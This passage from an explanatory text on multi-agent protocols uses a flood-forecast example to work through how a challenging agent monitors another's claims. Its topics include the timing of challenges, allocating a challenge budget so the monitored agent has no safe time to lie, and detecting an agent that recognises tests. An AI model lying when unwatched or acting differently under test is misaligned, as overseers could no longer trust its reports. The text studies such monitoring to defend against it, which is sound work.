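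Other agents may also act on a claim before A has defended it. If the road agent closes the river road one minute after hearing the forecast and A takes five minutes to answer B, any retraction comes four minutes after the closure, and an ambulance may already have had to take a longer route. The protocol could require agents to wait whenever a claim is challenged, but then any agent could block a flood warning by challenging it. A better rule would let agents act at once if they can easily reverse the action or if waiting is dangerous, and otherwise make them wait for an answer up to a fixed deadline.

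### Using one stage to direct the other

Designers can use design-time work to decide what a monitor should look for. If a proof that every dialogue ends assumes that agents never repeat a challenge, the monitor can watch for repeated challenges and warn the other agents when the proof no longer applies. It helps if both stages use the same version of the rules. Chesani's framework does this by using closely related languages to prove properties of a protocol, check a participant before it joins and monitor it afterwards.

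B can also use test results to decide which claims to challenge. Suppose testing shows that A makes 80% of its false claims, but only 10% of all its claims, when the gauge hasn't moved for an hour. B can challenge half of the claims made in these conditions without exceeding its budget of 5% of all claims. It then catches 30% of the false claims made in these conditions, or 24% of all false claims, compared with 3% before.

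If B challenged only claims made while the gauge was still, A could lie safely whenever it was moving. B could instead spend four fifths of its budget challenging 40% of the claims made while the gauge is still, and spread the rest at random over the others. B would still catch about 19% of false claims if A's pattern of errors stayed the same, and A would have no completely safe time to lie.

Run-time challenges can also inform design-time testing. When B exposes a false forecast, engineers can replay that night's data, find the cause and add similar cases to their tests. If the cause was a kind of gauge failure missing from their model, they can add it to the model and repeat the proof. They should keep the added cases separate from the random tests, because known failures can't be used to estimate how often A fails. Once they have changed A, the 300 clean results apply only to the old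 version.

The authority can also use random challenges to check whether its tests were realistic. Suppose B challenges 5,000 claims at random and exposes 90 false ones. If a challenge exposes 60% of false claims, there were probably about 150 among the 5,000, a rate of 3%. That is well above the 1% limit from the tests. The gap could mean that conditions have changed, that the tests left out a common fault or that A recognised the tests, and the authority should stop relying on the test result until it finds out why the rates differ. This comparison requires a good estimate of the 60% figure. The authority could get one by having a cooperating agent make claims it knows to be false and counting how many B exposes when it challenges them.
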